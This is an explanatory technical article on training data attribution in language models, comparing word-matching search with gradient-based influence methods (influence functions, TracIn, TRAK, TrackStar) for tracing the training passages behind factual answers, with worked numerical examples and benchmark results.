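# Training passages that state a fact and training passages that cause a prediction: attribution and influence in language models

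## What it means for a training passage to state a fact or to cause a prediction

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a large collection of passages, the training corpus, by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next word in each passage. Models pick up facts this way without anyone entering them one by one, so when a model answers a factual question, nobody can simply look up where the answer came from. Researchers can search the corpus for passages that state the fact, which is called factual attribution. They can also search for passages that changed the answer, by asking how much the answer's probability would change if the developers had left a passage out or added one. That change is the passage's influence. Since 2022, researchers who ran both searches on the same model have often found different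 passages.

An example helps. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, gave models the prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country:", to which the right completion is "USA". A prompt together with the completion whose source one seeks is a query. Now imagine that the corpus contains these three sentences (invented for illustration):

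- "Carleton College is a liberal arts college in Northfield, Minnesota, USA."
- "Tickets for the Carleton College spring concert go on sale on Friday."
- "Oberlin College is located in the United States."

The first sentence supports the answer, because anyone who accepts it must also accept that Carleton is in the USA. This relation is called entailment. The concert notice doesn't support the answer because it names Carleton but gives no country, and the Oberlin sentence doesn't because it gives the country of a different college.

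It is much harder to tell whether each sentence helped to produce the answer, and reading the sentences isn't enough to find out. The sentence about Northfield may have had almost no effect if the corpus already contained many like it. The Oberlin sentence may have helped teach the model that colleges with English names are usually American, and the model could then get Carleton right by guessing. A tendency to give an answer because it is common for that kind of question or name is called a prior.

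This also happens in real cases. Chang and colleagues ranked every passage in a corpus using TrackStar, a method that estimates the effect of adding a passage. One of their models predicted that Victoria Park is in the United Kingdom, and the top passage entails this answer because it describes the Victoria Park in east London. For the query that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor of political science in California. For the query that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, it was a passage about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw.

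### Two meanings of "attribution"

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the two searches separate names and definitions. A corroborative attribution pairs an output with a source that supports it. The source may contain the output word for word, contain a valid paraphrase of it, or logically imply it. The source can be any document, whether or not the model trained on it. If a different model gave the same answer, the same sources would corroborate it.

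A contributive attribution draws only on the training data. It scores a source by comparing the actual model with a hypothetical one that never trained on that source. One can compare the two models' loss on the answer, which is low when a model gives the answer high probability, or compare the text they produce. Worledge and colleagues illustrate the second option with a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If the model would output "at least 3,000 kilometers" without a certain source, that source contributed, because the new output does not imply the original claim. If the model would instead output "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute in this sense, since only the wording changed.

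The two kinds of attribution serve different purposes. To check a fact, a reader needs only one trustworthy source that entails it. Paying authors for their share in an output requires contributive attribution, and a fairly complete version of it, since missing a major contributor could have legal consequences. Debugging needs both kinds. An engineer who wants to remove the cause of a wrong answer has to know which passages made the model more likely to give it, but Worledge and colleagues point out that contributive methods can flag passages with no visible connection to the topic, and deleting those may not change what the answer means. Proving that a model memorized a passage also requires both, because the output must match the passage and the passage must have influenced the output.

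The field that links outputs to training examples is called "training data attribution", but most of its methods estimate influence, which is the effect of adding or removing a passage. From here on, "attribution" on its own means factual attribution.

### Searching for text that states the fact

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses text matching alone to compare a model's answer with all of its training data, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The system works with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data are public. It first finds the longest stretches of the answer that also occur word for word in the data. It keeps those that are long and made of uncommon words, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer, and fetches up to ten documents for each. Then it sorts the documents by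 relevance. The whole process takes about four and a half seconds for a typical answer.

Liu and colleagues suggest fact-checking as one use of OLMoTrace. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found web pages with those exact words, and a user could open the original page and judge its reliability. Liu and colleagues use the heuristic that training text which overlaps with an output probably influenced it, but OLMoTrace doesn't examine the model's parameters or retrain anything, and it makes no measurement that could confirm this influence. They warn against reading the matches as causes. They also warn against reading them as supporting evidence, which is right because a sentence can appear word for word in a list of popular myths.

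The sorting step uses BM25, which also serves as the standard baseline in most of the experiments on this subject. BM25 is a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In the variant that Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used, the weight of a word t is

log( (C − count(t) + 0.5) / (count(t) + 0.5) + 1 )

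where C is the number of documents in the corpus and count(t) is the number that contain the word. Take a corpus of a million documents. If "Carleton" appears in 100 of them, its weight is about 9.2. If "country" appears in 200,000, its weight is about 1.6, and a word like "the", in 950,000 documents, gets 0.05. So a passage earns far more for mentioning Carleton than for sharing the rest of the question. The Oberlin sentence sinks, while the Northfield sentence beats the concert notice because it also contains "USA".

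Embedding search compares texts by meaning instead of by shared words. A separate neural network turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. The search then ranks passages by how closely the direction of their vectors matches that of the query's. Chang and colleagues used an embedding model named Gecko, with 768 numbers per text. It can find a passage that calls Carleton "a small school in Minnesota" even if the passage shares few words with the prompt. Neither BM25 nor Gecko uses the model whose answer is in question, so each would return the same passages whether or not that model gives Carleton's location correctly.

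Researchers grade such searches with two scores. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first entailing passage. Suppose the first entailing passage is at rank 1 for one query and rank 4 for another, and the search never finds one for a third. The MRR is then (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.42. Recall@10 is the share of queries with an entailing passage in the top ten, here two out of three, or 0.67. A search can score perfectly on both even if the passages it finds had no effect on the model.

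### Removing passages and training again

The most direct way to find out whether a passage caused an answer is to remove it from the corpus, retrain the model, and compare the two models' predictions. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a model's predictions would change without a given training point. The leave-one-out effect of a passage is the retrained model's loss on the query minus the original model's loss. If it's positive, removing the passage made the answer less probable, so the passage had supported it.

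Nobody can compute the leave-one-out effect for every passage, because each passage would need its own complete training run, and the corpus that Chang and colleagues used has 365 million passages. The starting parameters and the order of the passages also vary by chance, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives this sensitivity to chance as one reason to doubt that the leave-one-out effect is a good target, even if it could be computed exactly.

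A worse problem, which more computing power would not fix, is that passages can each have a leave-one-out effect of zero even when together they teach the model a fact. Suppose a thousand passages state that Carleton is in the USA, and any one of them is enough to teach it. If one is removed, the model answers exactly as before, so that passage's leave-one-out effect is zero. The same is true of each of the others, so the thousand effects add up to zero, although removing all thousand passages would make the model lose the answer (unless it could still guess it). *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) contains a proof for an idealized case of this kind. When the data fall into clusters and one surviving member is enough to cover a cluster, every point in a redundant data set has a leave-one-out value of exactly zero.

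Earlier work describes the same difficulty. *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) gives the example of two duplicate training points. Removing one may change nothing, even though removing both changes the model a great deal. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) considers two copyright owners with nearly identical material. A payment scheme based on leave-one-out scores would pay each of them almost nothing.

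All three papers turn to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. A passage's Shapley value is the improvement it brings when it is added to the passages before it, averaged over all possible orders. In the Carleton example, only the first passage added brings any improvement, and each is equally likely to come first, so each gets a thousandth of the credit. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but a simpler description of the cause is that the group caused the answer and no single member was necessary, which can be tested by removing the group. If removing a single passage has zero effect, that means only that the others were enough to produce the answer without it.

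Real models don't learn a fact all at once from one sentence, so removing one of a thousand repetitions probably has a tiny effect rather than none. An effect that small would be very hard to tell apart from the chance variation between training runs.

Removing a passage from past training also has a different effect from adding one now. If the corpus states a fact a thousand times, removing every statement may make the model lose the answer, while adding one more hardly changes a model that is already confident. If the corpus never mentions the fact, there is nothing to remove, but one new passage might teach it. The model also learned a great deal more after seeing a passage early in training, whereas a new passage is added after training has finished. Chang and colleagues measured the effect of adding a passage with a tail-patch score, the change in the answer's probability after one extra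 training step on that passage. A large score is good evidence that the passage can push the model toward the answer now, but weaker evidence about how the model came to give that answer.

### The influence function

Retraining takes so much compute that most methods estimate its result from the finished model alone. The estimate comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it into machine learning. It uses the gradient, a list of numbers that measure how the loss on a text would change with a small change to each parameter. The derivation has five steps and uses θ for the parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on passage z, and n for the number of passages.

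1. Assume that training found the parameters θ* with the lowest possible average loss over all n passages.
2. Give one passage z a little extra weight ε in that average. The lowest point moves to a new place, θ(ε). Setting ε to −1/n cancels the passage's weight, which is the same as removing it. Setting ε to +1/n adds a second copy.
3. At a lowest point the slope is zero. So at θ(ε) the average gradient over the corpus, plus ε times the gradient of z, equals zero.
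4. Ask how this balance shifts as ε starts to grow from zero. The answer is H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, where ∇L is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes its curvature. Solving for the movement gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).
5. Multiply by the gradient of the query q to turn movement of the parameters into change in the query's loss, and set ε to −1/n.

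The predicted effect of removing z on the query's loss is then

(1/n) · ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

A positive value means removing the passage would make the answer less probable. Papers differ on the sign because some report the effect of adding weight and others the effect of removing weight.

A passage scores high when a training step on it would move the parameters in a direction that also lowers the loss on the query. The Hessian corrects for what Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points. If moving in some direction would raise the loss on many other passages, the model will barely move that way, and the passage's effect shrinks. The effect grows when the move would hardly change the loss on other passages.

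A toy case shows how accurate the estimate is. Let the "passages" be the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, let the model have one parameter θ, and let the loss on each number be half its squared distance from θ. The best θ is the mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing it shifts θ by −6/5 = −1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true shift is −1.5. For adding a second copy of the 10, the formula predicts +1.2, and the true shift is +1. The formula always predicts equal and opposite shifts for adding and removing a passage. Grosse and colleagues, who define influence by adding a passage, note that the two formulations are equivalent for this reason. However, the equivalence holds only for the approximation, which in the toy case understates the effect of removal and overstates the effect of addition. With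 millions of passages, the error becomes negligible for any single passage but not for large groups.

The usual way to score a group of passages is to add up the members' scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) keeps one more term of the approximation, which depends on how similarly each pair of members acts on the query. For near-duplicates, this term grows with the square of the group's size. If one passage contributes 0.01 to the ordinary sum and the extra term for a group of k copies is 0.0002 × k², then removing 20 copies raises the loss by 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28, while adding 20 lowers it by only 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12. The ordinary sum gives 0.20 in both cases. In tests against actual retraining on small classifiers, none of them language models, the version with the extra term ranked groups substantially better than the sum did.

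The plain sum is still somewhat useful for ranking. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) compared the predicted and actual effects of removing many kinds of groups and found a surprisingly strong correlation, even where the predicted sizes were far off. They also showed mathematically that this correlation isn't guaranteed. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes their predictions as typically underestimating a group's actual effect.

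### What the derivation assumes, and what replaces the Hessian

The derivation requires a converged model, with its parameters exactly at a single lowest point of the loss. The loss must also curve upward in every direction there, because otherwise H has no usable inverse. Large networks meet neither condition. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that they have so many parameters that many settings fit the data equally well, and that developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes the original formula's poor performance in practice to these broken assumptions.

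The standard fix is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix and then add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. The Gauss–Newton matrix gives the curvature the loss would have if the model's outputs were linear in its parameters, and for the usual loss this curvature is never negative. Adding λ, which is called damping, ensures that the matrix can always be inverted.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows, however, that the repaired formula approximates the effect of starting from the finished model and slightly changing one passage's weight, and no longer approximates retraining without the passage. The effect it approximates, called the proximal Bregman response function, includes penalties for disturbing the model's other predictions and for moving far from its current parameters. This is closer to adding a passage now than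 to having left one out of training. Grosse and colleagues accept this and say they expect the method to miss large reorganizations inside a model during training. So when an influence function and a removal test disagree about a passage, the influence function may still have computed the response function correctly.

The remaining obstacle is the size of the matrix. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the full matrix has 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns, so methods for language models use one of several substitutes for it.

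The option that takes the least compute is the identity matrix, which ignores curvature and makes the score the similarity between the passage's gradient and the query's. This approach goes back to TracIn, which adds up such similarities over several points in training. Worledge and colleagues leave TracIn out of their framework because it describes what happened during training but doesn't define what would have happened without the passage.

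A second stand-in is the gradient autocorrelation matrix. Its entries are the products of every pair of entries in a passage's gradient, averaged over the corpus. Directions in which many passages have large gradients get large values, so multiplying a gradient by the matrix's inverse shrinks its components in those directions. Factual queries tend to share a template, and without a correction the top passages may match the phrase "is located in the following country" and have nothing to do with Carleton. TrackStar uses this matrix, computed from gradients compressed by random projection to a manageable length.

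Kronecker-factored curvature, or K-FAC, approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix more closely and treats each layer of the network separately. Within a layer, a gradient is the product of the incoming signals and the error signals coming back. K-FAC assumes that these vary independently, so it can store two small matrices instead of one huge one. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have a million each. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the main directions that K-FAC finds and makes another pass over the data to measure the curvature along each of them directly. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters, although they counted only the multilayer perceptron weights in each layer.

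Several recent methods, including TrackStar, also scale every gradient to the same length before comparing them, so that long passages with large gradients don't fill the top of every ranking. The resulting score is a similarity between −1 and 1, which ranks passages but no longer estimates the change in loss. Gradients also shrink once the model predicts a text confidently (saturation), so a passage the model learned from early in training may have only a small gradient in the finished model.

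Even if the Hessian takes little compute to approximate, computing the required gradient for every candidate passage in a full corpus takes as much compute as training the model did. One of the shortcuts Grosse and colleagues tried was to select 10,000 candidates per query with their variant of BM25 and compute gradients only for those. They warn that this biases the results. A passage that shares no words with the query never gets an influence score, however much it may have affected the model's answer.

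## Fine-tuned models in 2022 and 2023: word matching against gradients

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) posed the problem of fact tracing, which is finding the training examples that taught a model to make a particular factual claim. Worledge and colleagues later cited fact tracing as a setting where attribution is both corroborative and contributive, because the training example has to state the fact and also be where the model learned it. In 2022 nobody knew how often the same passage does both, but Akyürek and colleagues assumed that it usually does when they built their benchmark, FTRACE.

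### The FTRACE benchmark

To test whether a search finds the passages that taught a model a fact, researchers need to know which passages those are. Nobody knows which pretraining passages taught a model that Mishal Husain works for the BBC, so Akyürek and colleagues taught a model facts themselves. They took mT5-base, a pretrained multilingual model with 580 million parameters, and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of sentences. They reasoned that if the model got a fact wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, it must have learned the fact from those sentences.

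The sentences in FTRACE-TREX, the half of the benchmark with real facts, come from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. An existing dataset, T-REx, labels each sentence with the facts it expresses. For each fact, Akyürek and colleagues blanked out the subject or the object and trained the model to fill the gap, so that "Paris is the capital of France" might become "___ is the capital of France". This gave 1,560,453 training examples. The 31,479 queries are short template sentences such as "Mishal Husain works for ___". An example counts as a true source for a query if its sentence is labeled with the same fact. A query has 83 such examples on average, because one sentence can yield several examples with different gaps.

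Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on the queries from 24.3% to 47.4%. For the main comparison, Akyürek and colleagues kept only the facts that the model seemed to have learned during fine-tuning. For each of these facts, the right answer was not among the model's top three guesses before fine-tuning but was its first guess afterwards.

The study compared BM25 with two methods that use the model, TracIn and Embed. TracIn used gradients from three points in training, scaled to equal length and adjusted to match the training algorithm's actual updates. Embed compared the vectors that mT5 produces while processing the two texts.

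Scoring one query's candidates with gradients took about 15 minutes, and at that rate a search through all 1.56 million examples would have taken around six weeks per query. Each method therefore ranked only the labelled examples and 300 distractors: BM25's top 100, 100 random examples with the same answer as the query, and 100 random examples of any kind. Leaving out the other distractors can only move a labelled example up the ranking, so TracIn and Embed scored at least as high as they would have in a full search. BM25's scores are exact, because the candidates already include everything it would rank near the top. A method that lost to BM25 on MRR here would therefore also lose in a full search.

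### BM25's lead and three explanations for it

Both methods did worse than word matching. The table gives averages over three random samples of 200 queries. Recall@10 here is the share of a query's labelled passages that appear in the top ten, which is stricter than counting the queries with at least one labelled passage in the top ten. The "pretrained" columns use gradients and vectors from mT5 before fine-tuning.

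| Method | MRR, fine-tuned | MRR, pretrained | Recall@10, fine-tuned | Recall@10, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (uses no model) | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Embed | 0.643 | 0.606 | 0.579 | 0.549 |
| TracIn | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.560 | 0.575 |
| TracIn + Embed | 0.585 | 0.677 | 0.617 | 0.616 |
| Any example with the right answer | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.103 | 0.103 |

BM25 clearly led on MRR, even though it used default settings and Akyürek and colleagues had tuned the other methods extensively. The sum of TracIn and Embed matched it on recall. For the query "Kenneth Leighton plays ___" (the answer is piano), BM25's top three passages were all versions of one sentence about a piano piece that Leighton composed. TracIn's top three were about a former pupil of Leighton Park School, a priest named Kenneth Bray and a church on Leighton Road in Ipswich.

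Akyürek and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result. The first is saturation. If the model could almost answer a query before fine-tuning, TracIn had little left to measure. The second is that mT5's pretraining corpus included all of Wikipedia, so the influence on an answer may be spread over many similar passages, each giving only a weak signal. The third is that the queries and training sentences share many words, which suits BM25. Embed probably benefited from shared words too, because it worked best with vectors from the model's first layer, which mostly reflect the words themselves.

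TracIn did better with gradients from early in pretraining (0.624) than with gradients from fine-tuning (0.486), which fits the saturation explanation. This result also casts doubt on MRR as a measure of influence, because gradients from before fine-tuning can't reflect what the fine-tuning sentences did to the model, yet they were better at finding the labelled ones.

FTRACE-SYNTH, the other half of the benchmark, removes all three problems. Akyürek and colleagues invented 5,000 entities with names like "entity-4" and linked them at random, using relations such as "was born in". The model could not have seen these facts before or inferred them from others. Each entity had four spellings, two of them in Roman numerals, and each relation had two wordings, which left BM25 fewer words to match. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0 to 81%. TracIn now ranked a labelled passage first for every query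 (an MRR of 1.00), Embed scored slightly lower, and BM25 scored 0.88. Of the passages in TracIn's top ten, 99.5% were labelled sources, compared with 52% for BM25.

So gradients can find the passages that state a fact when the model has no other way to learn it. It's less clear which change produced this result, because the synthetic data removed both the model's earlier knowledge and the shared words that BM25 relies on. BM25 cannot match "entity-4" to "IV-entity", so the design of the data partly explains why it did worse than gradients.

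The small candidate sets also affected the results a great deal. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on FTRACE-TREX with one pool of 10,000 passages for 100 queries. It scored each method by F1, which is high only if the method finds most of the labelled passages and little else. BM25 scored 0.40, TracIn 0.02 and Embed 0.01. A language model that read candidate passages and judged whether each supported the query scored 0.72. Chen and colleagues treat fact tracing purely as a search for supporting text, and for that purpose reading the passages clearly works better than comparing gradients.

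### TRAK and the removal test

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, tested whether the passages that BM25 found had any effect on the model by removing them and fine-tuning again. Their method, TRAK, estimates influence in roughly the same way as an influence function. For each training example it computes the gradient of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and compresses that gradient by random projection. The score of example i for query q is then

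φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(i) · (1 − pᵢ)

where φ is a compressed gradient and Φ is the table of compressed gradients for the whole training set. The matrix ΦᵀΦ is the gradient autocorrelation matrix. The factor (1 − pᵢ) lowers the score of examples that the model already predicts confidently. TRAK averages these quantities over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and finally shrinks all scores toward zero so that the smallest disappear.

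Park and colleagues designed TRAK to predict how a model's outputs change when its training set changes. To test it, they trained models on 100 random halves of a dataset and checked how well each method's scores predicted the order of the models' outputs. On the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, the rank correlation was 0.42 for TRAK, 0.11 for influence functions and 0.08 for TracIn, where 1 is perfect.

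On FTRACE-TREX, however, TRAK also lost to BM25, with an MRR of 0.42 against 0.77. TracIn scored 0.09, compared with 0.49 in the 2022 experiment. Park and colleagues attributed this difference to their smaller model, the 300-million-parameter mT5-small, but details of the set-up may have contributed. In the 2022 tests on the pretrained model, TracIn lost 0.33 of its MRR when the gradients were not scaled to equal length. TRAK's score depends heavily on the small candidate sets. Chang and colleagues saw it fall from 0.40 to 0.001 when TRAK searched 19.6 million sentences.

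For the removal test, Park and colleagues chose 50 facts that mT5-small got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They made three reduced training sets: one without TRAK's top 500 examples for each fact, one without BM25's top 500 for each fact, and one without any example labelled as stating one of the facts. They then fine-tuned the pretrained mT5-small on each reduced set and averaged the results over eight models.

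| Examples removed | Number removed, of 1,560,453 | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's choices | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's choices | 18,146 | 10% |
| All labelled passages | 10,780 | 12% |

Accuracy on these facts started at 100% because Park and colleagues had picked facts that the fully fine-tuned model got right. Models trained without any of the labelled passages still answered about 88% of the questions correctly. Removing the passages TRAK chose lowered accuracy by nearly three times as much, even though TRAK was much worse at finding the labelled passages. The size of the sets might explain part of TRAK's advantage over the labelled passages, but not its advantage over BM25, whose set was slightly larger.

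These falls probably overstate the effect of removing the passages. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran the test and found that models retrained with nothing removed answered only about 86% of the chosen facts. Removing the passages chosen by TRAK as published caused a smaller fall than removing BM25's (8 points against 15), although a version of TRAK with a different loss caused a fall of 40. If the 2023 models had a similar shortfall, it could account for the whole effect of removing BM25's choices or the labelled passages. The result for the labelled passages would then be even more striking, because removing them would have had almost no effect.

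### How a method can lose at retrieval and win at removal

MRR depends only on the rank of the first labelled passage, while the removal test depends on the combined effect of several hundred passages per fact. In an invented example, one sentence states that Giulia Ferrari is a citizen of Italy, and 300 others state that people with similar names are Italian. BM25 ranks the sentence about Ferrari first and scores 1. A gradient method ranks three of the others above it and scores 0.25. The model can still guess "Italy" from her name if the sentence about her is removed, but it may lose the link between such names and Italy if the 300 others are removed.

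Park and colleagues suggest that a model might combine "The largest pyramid is in Giza" with "Giza is a city in Egypt" to name the country with the largest pyramid, though neither sentence alone states the answer. They also suggest that a model might learn from the form of a sentence, so "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" could help it call a person from Korea "Korean".

They conclude that TRAK's low retrieval score reflects the benchmark rather than a flaw in TRAK. That is fair if the goal is to measure influence, which they call "behavior tracing". But the benchmark is still useful to a reader who wants a supporting sentence, because it shows that BM25 finds one more often than TRAK does.

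The removal test is also limited, because Park and colleagues report accuracy only on the 50 chosen facts. If removing the passages TRAK selected also made the model worse at, for example, every question about citizenship, then the model had learned a general pattern from them, and they had no special connection to the fact in the query. They would still count as influential, but would be of little use to an engineer who wanted to correct a single answer.

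### Missing labels and earlier knowledge

One objection is that the labels are wrong or incomplete. T-REx's labels are partly machine-generated, and Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that they contain errors. They also note that the labels mostly cover literal statements, so "Obama was born in Honolulu" may not count as a source for his birth in Hawaii. The labels also credit some sentences with facts they don't state. The sentence about Leighton's piano piece counts as stating that he plays the piano, but it only says that he wrote for it.

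If some labels were missing, removing all the labelled statements of a fact would leave others in the training set, and the model could learn from those. This probably happened for some facts. But most of the missed statements would name the subject of the query, and names are rare words, so BM25 should rank those statements high. Removing BM25's choices should then have hurt the model much more than removing the labelled passages. It caused a fall of 10%, against 12% for the labelled passages. Missing labels therefore can't easily explain the result unless the missed passages don't name the subject, and such passages are mostly the indirect kind that Park and colleagues describe.

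The other objection is that mT5 may have known the facts before fine-tuning, because its pretraining corpus included the Wikipedia articles from which the fine-tuning sentences come. A correct answer missing from the model's top three guesses might still have ranked fourth, and Akyürek and colleagues concede that such answers may be "close to the surface". Fine-tuning might then have taught the model little more than how to answer this type of question, so it would not have needed any single statement of the fact. This would explain why removing all the labelled passages had so little effect. The synthetic facts, which the model could not have known already, support this explanation because TracIn found their labelled passages almost perfectly, but neither experiment tested the effect of removing those passages.

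Even if fine-tuning only brought out facts that mT5 had partly learned before, attribution and influence still differ, because the examples that brought them out influenced the answers whether or not they stated the facts.

### What fine-tuning leaves open about pretraining

Removing a sentence from the fine-tuning set leaves its copy in the pretraining corpus, so the retrained model still starts with whatever it learned from that copy. The 2023 test therefore measured what mT5-small needed from fine-tuning in order to answer. It couldn't show where the model first learned a fact, and Chang and colleagues point to evidence that language models get much of their knowledge from pretraining.

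The training text was also unusual, because every FTRACE example was a short text with a gap where a fact belonged, much like the queries. A pretraining passage can be a whole web page that states the fact in a few words, in which case most of the passage's gradient is unrelated to the fact. Both models were also small, and a larger one might rely less on guesses from names and more on the statements in its training text.

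A removal test for pretraining would have to repeat the entire training run from random parameters without the chosen passages. Park and colleagues could fine-tune a 300-million-parameter model eight times for each reduced set, but Chang and colleagues judged even one removal test impractical for full-scale pretraining and used the tail-patch score instead.

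## An 8-billion-parameter model and its whole training corpus: the TrackStar experiment

In October 2024, Chang and colleagues extended the comparison from fine-tuning to pretraining. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch and searched its entire training corpus for the sources of its factual answers. BM25 was much more likely than TrackStar, their gradient method, to find a passage that states the fact. But when they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer about 2.5 times as much as BM25's. Chang and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in April 2025, concluded that the passages that entail a fact are not necessarily the ones that most influence a model to express it. Their evidence for this is good for passages added to a finished model but much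 weaker for the passages that originally taught the model the fact.

### The model, the corpus and the facts

Chang and colleagues trained the model for two passes over the English part of C4, a collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. They also trained models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, but their main results come from the largest model.

The facts came from T-REx, the dataset behind FTRACE-TREX. Each fact is a triple such as (Carleton College, country, USA), and Chang and colleagues wrote a prompt template for each of 97 types of relation. They sampled 5,415 facts, with up to 1,000 from each of six frequency bands. The two entities co-occur in at most ten passages of C4 in the lowest band and in 100,000 to a million in the highest. They also limited how often the same answer appears and how many facts all three models got wrong. The 8-billion-parameter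 model correctly completed only 32.4% of all T-REx prompts but about 71% of those in this sample, so most of the experiment concerns facts that the model could already give correctly.

The experiment included two searches for each fact. The first covered 19.6 million sentences from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. T-REx labels which of these sentences state which fact, with an average of 2.5 sentences per fact. The model had trained on C4 rather than on this set, so one of these sentences could have helped cause an answer only if C4 contained a copy. The first search therefore shows which sentences would change the model if someone added them to its training data. The second search covered all 365 million passages of C4, the model's entire training corpus.

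### How TrackStar scores a passage

TrackStar compresses the gradient of each text into a shorter vector G, and ranks passages by how closely the direction of their vectors matches that of the query's. For a text z and a query q,

G(z) = R^(−1/2) · P · (∇L(z) / √V)

score(z, q) = G(z) · G(q) / (|G(z)| |G(q)|)

TrackStar starts with the loss gradient ∇L(z), which has one number for every parameter except those in the layer that turns tokens into vectors. The loss covers every token of a training passage but only the completion of a query, so the gradient for the Carleton query describes which changes to the parameters would make "USA" more likely.

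TrackStar then divides each number in the gradient by √V, where V estimates that parameter's typical squared gradient. Some parameters have large gradients on almost every text and would otherwise dominate the comparison. If one parameter's gradients are typically ten times as large as another's, it contributes a hundred times as much to a dot product, because its gradients for both the passage and the query are ten times as large. Adafactor, the algorithm that trained the model, already keeps this estimate, so the correction takes little extra work.

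The next step, random projection, reduces about 8 billion numbers to 65,536. TrackStar divides the model's 32 layers into eight blocks and handles two kinds of weights separately in each, which makes 16 groups. It multiplies each group's gradient matrix by a small random matrix on either side, which leaves 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers per group. The projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. The compressed gradients for C4 still take up 87 terabytes, but Chang and colleagues could compute them once and reuse them for every query. This let them score the whole corpus and avoid the bias that Grosse and colleagues warned about when a word search chooses the candidates.

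Multiplying by R^(−1/2) shrinks the directions that many texts share. R is a mixture of two gradient autocorrelation matrices:

R = λ R_eval + (1 − λ) R_train

TrackStar computes R_train from the candidate passages and R_eval from the queries. R_eval shrinks the directions that belong to the prompts' shared wording, but used alone it would also enlarge directions that are rare among the queries far too much. Chang and colleagues chose λ so that the correction shrinks roughly the 1,000 strongest directions of the queries, which gave 0.90 for the Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for C4, whose longer passages have larger gradients.

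Finally, TrackStar scales both vectors to length 1 and takes their dot product, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the query's vector is (1, 2), a long passage about something else has the vector (10, 1), and a short passage about Carleton has the vector (1, 2). The raw dot products are 1 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 12 for the long passage and 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 for the short one. The long passage scores higher because its gradient is large. After scaling, the long passage scores 12 / (√5 × √101) = 0.53 and the short one scores 5 / (√5 × √5) = 1.

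None of these corrections is certain to help. The blog post *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left* tries them on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and checks how often an image of the same digit scores higher than an image of a different one. Dividing by √V raised this rate from 72.8% to 95.4% when the images contained large but irrelevant features, but lowered it from 100% to 95.4% on clean images. With projected gradients, a correction that used only R_train lowered the rate from 71.9% to 64.1%, while the mixture raised it to 76.1%. Shrinking a common direction helps only if that direction is misleading, and images of the same digit have useful features in common. The toy network is meant as an illustration, not as evidence about language models.

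### Grading the passages

Chang and colleagues measured factual attribution with MRR and recall@10. They used T-REx's labels for the Wikipedia sentences. C4 has no such labels, so they used a classifier, an 11-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to predict whether one text entails another. They ran it on each passage three sentences at a time and counted the passage as entailing the fact if any three sentences scored at least 0.5. When they checked the classifier's outputs by hand, they found a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%. About half of the errors were borderline cases in which a passage suggests a fact without strictly entailing it.

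The researchers measured influence with the tail-patch score, which is the change in the right answer's probability after one extra training step on a passage. They kept all the pretraining settings for this step and took it separately for each of the top ten passages, starting from the finished model each time. They then averaged the changes over passages and queries. A score of +0.90% means that the probability rises by 0.9 percentage points on average, for example from 20% to 20.9%.

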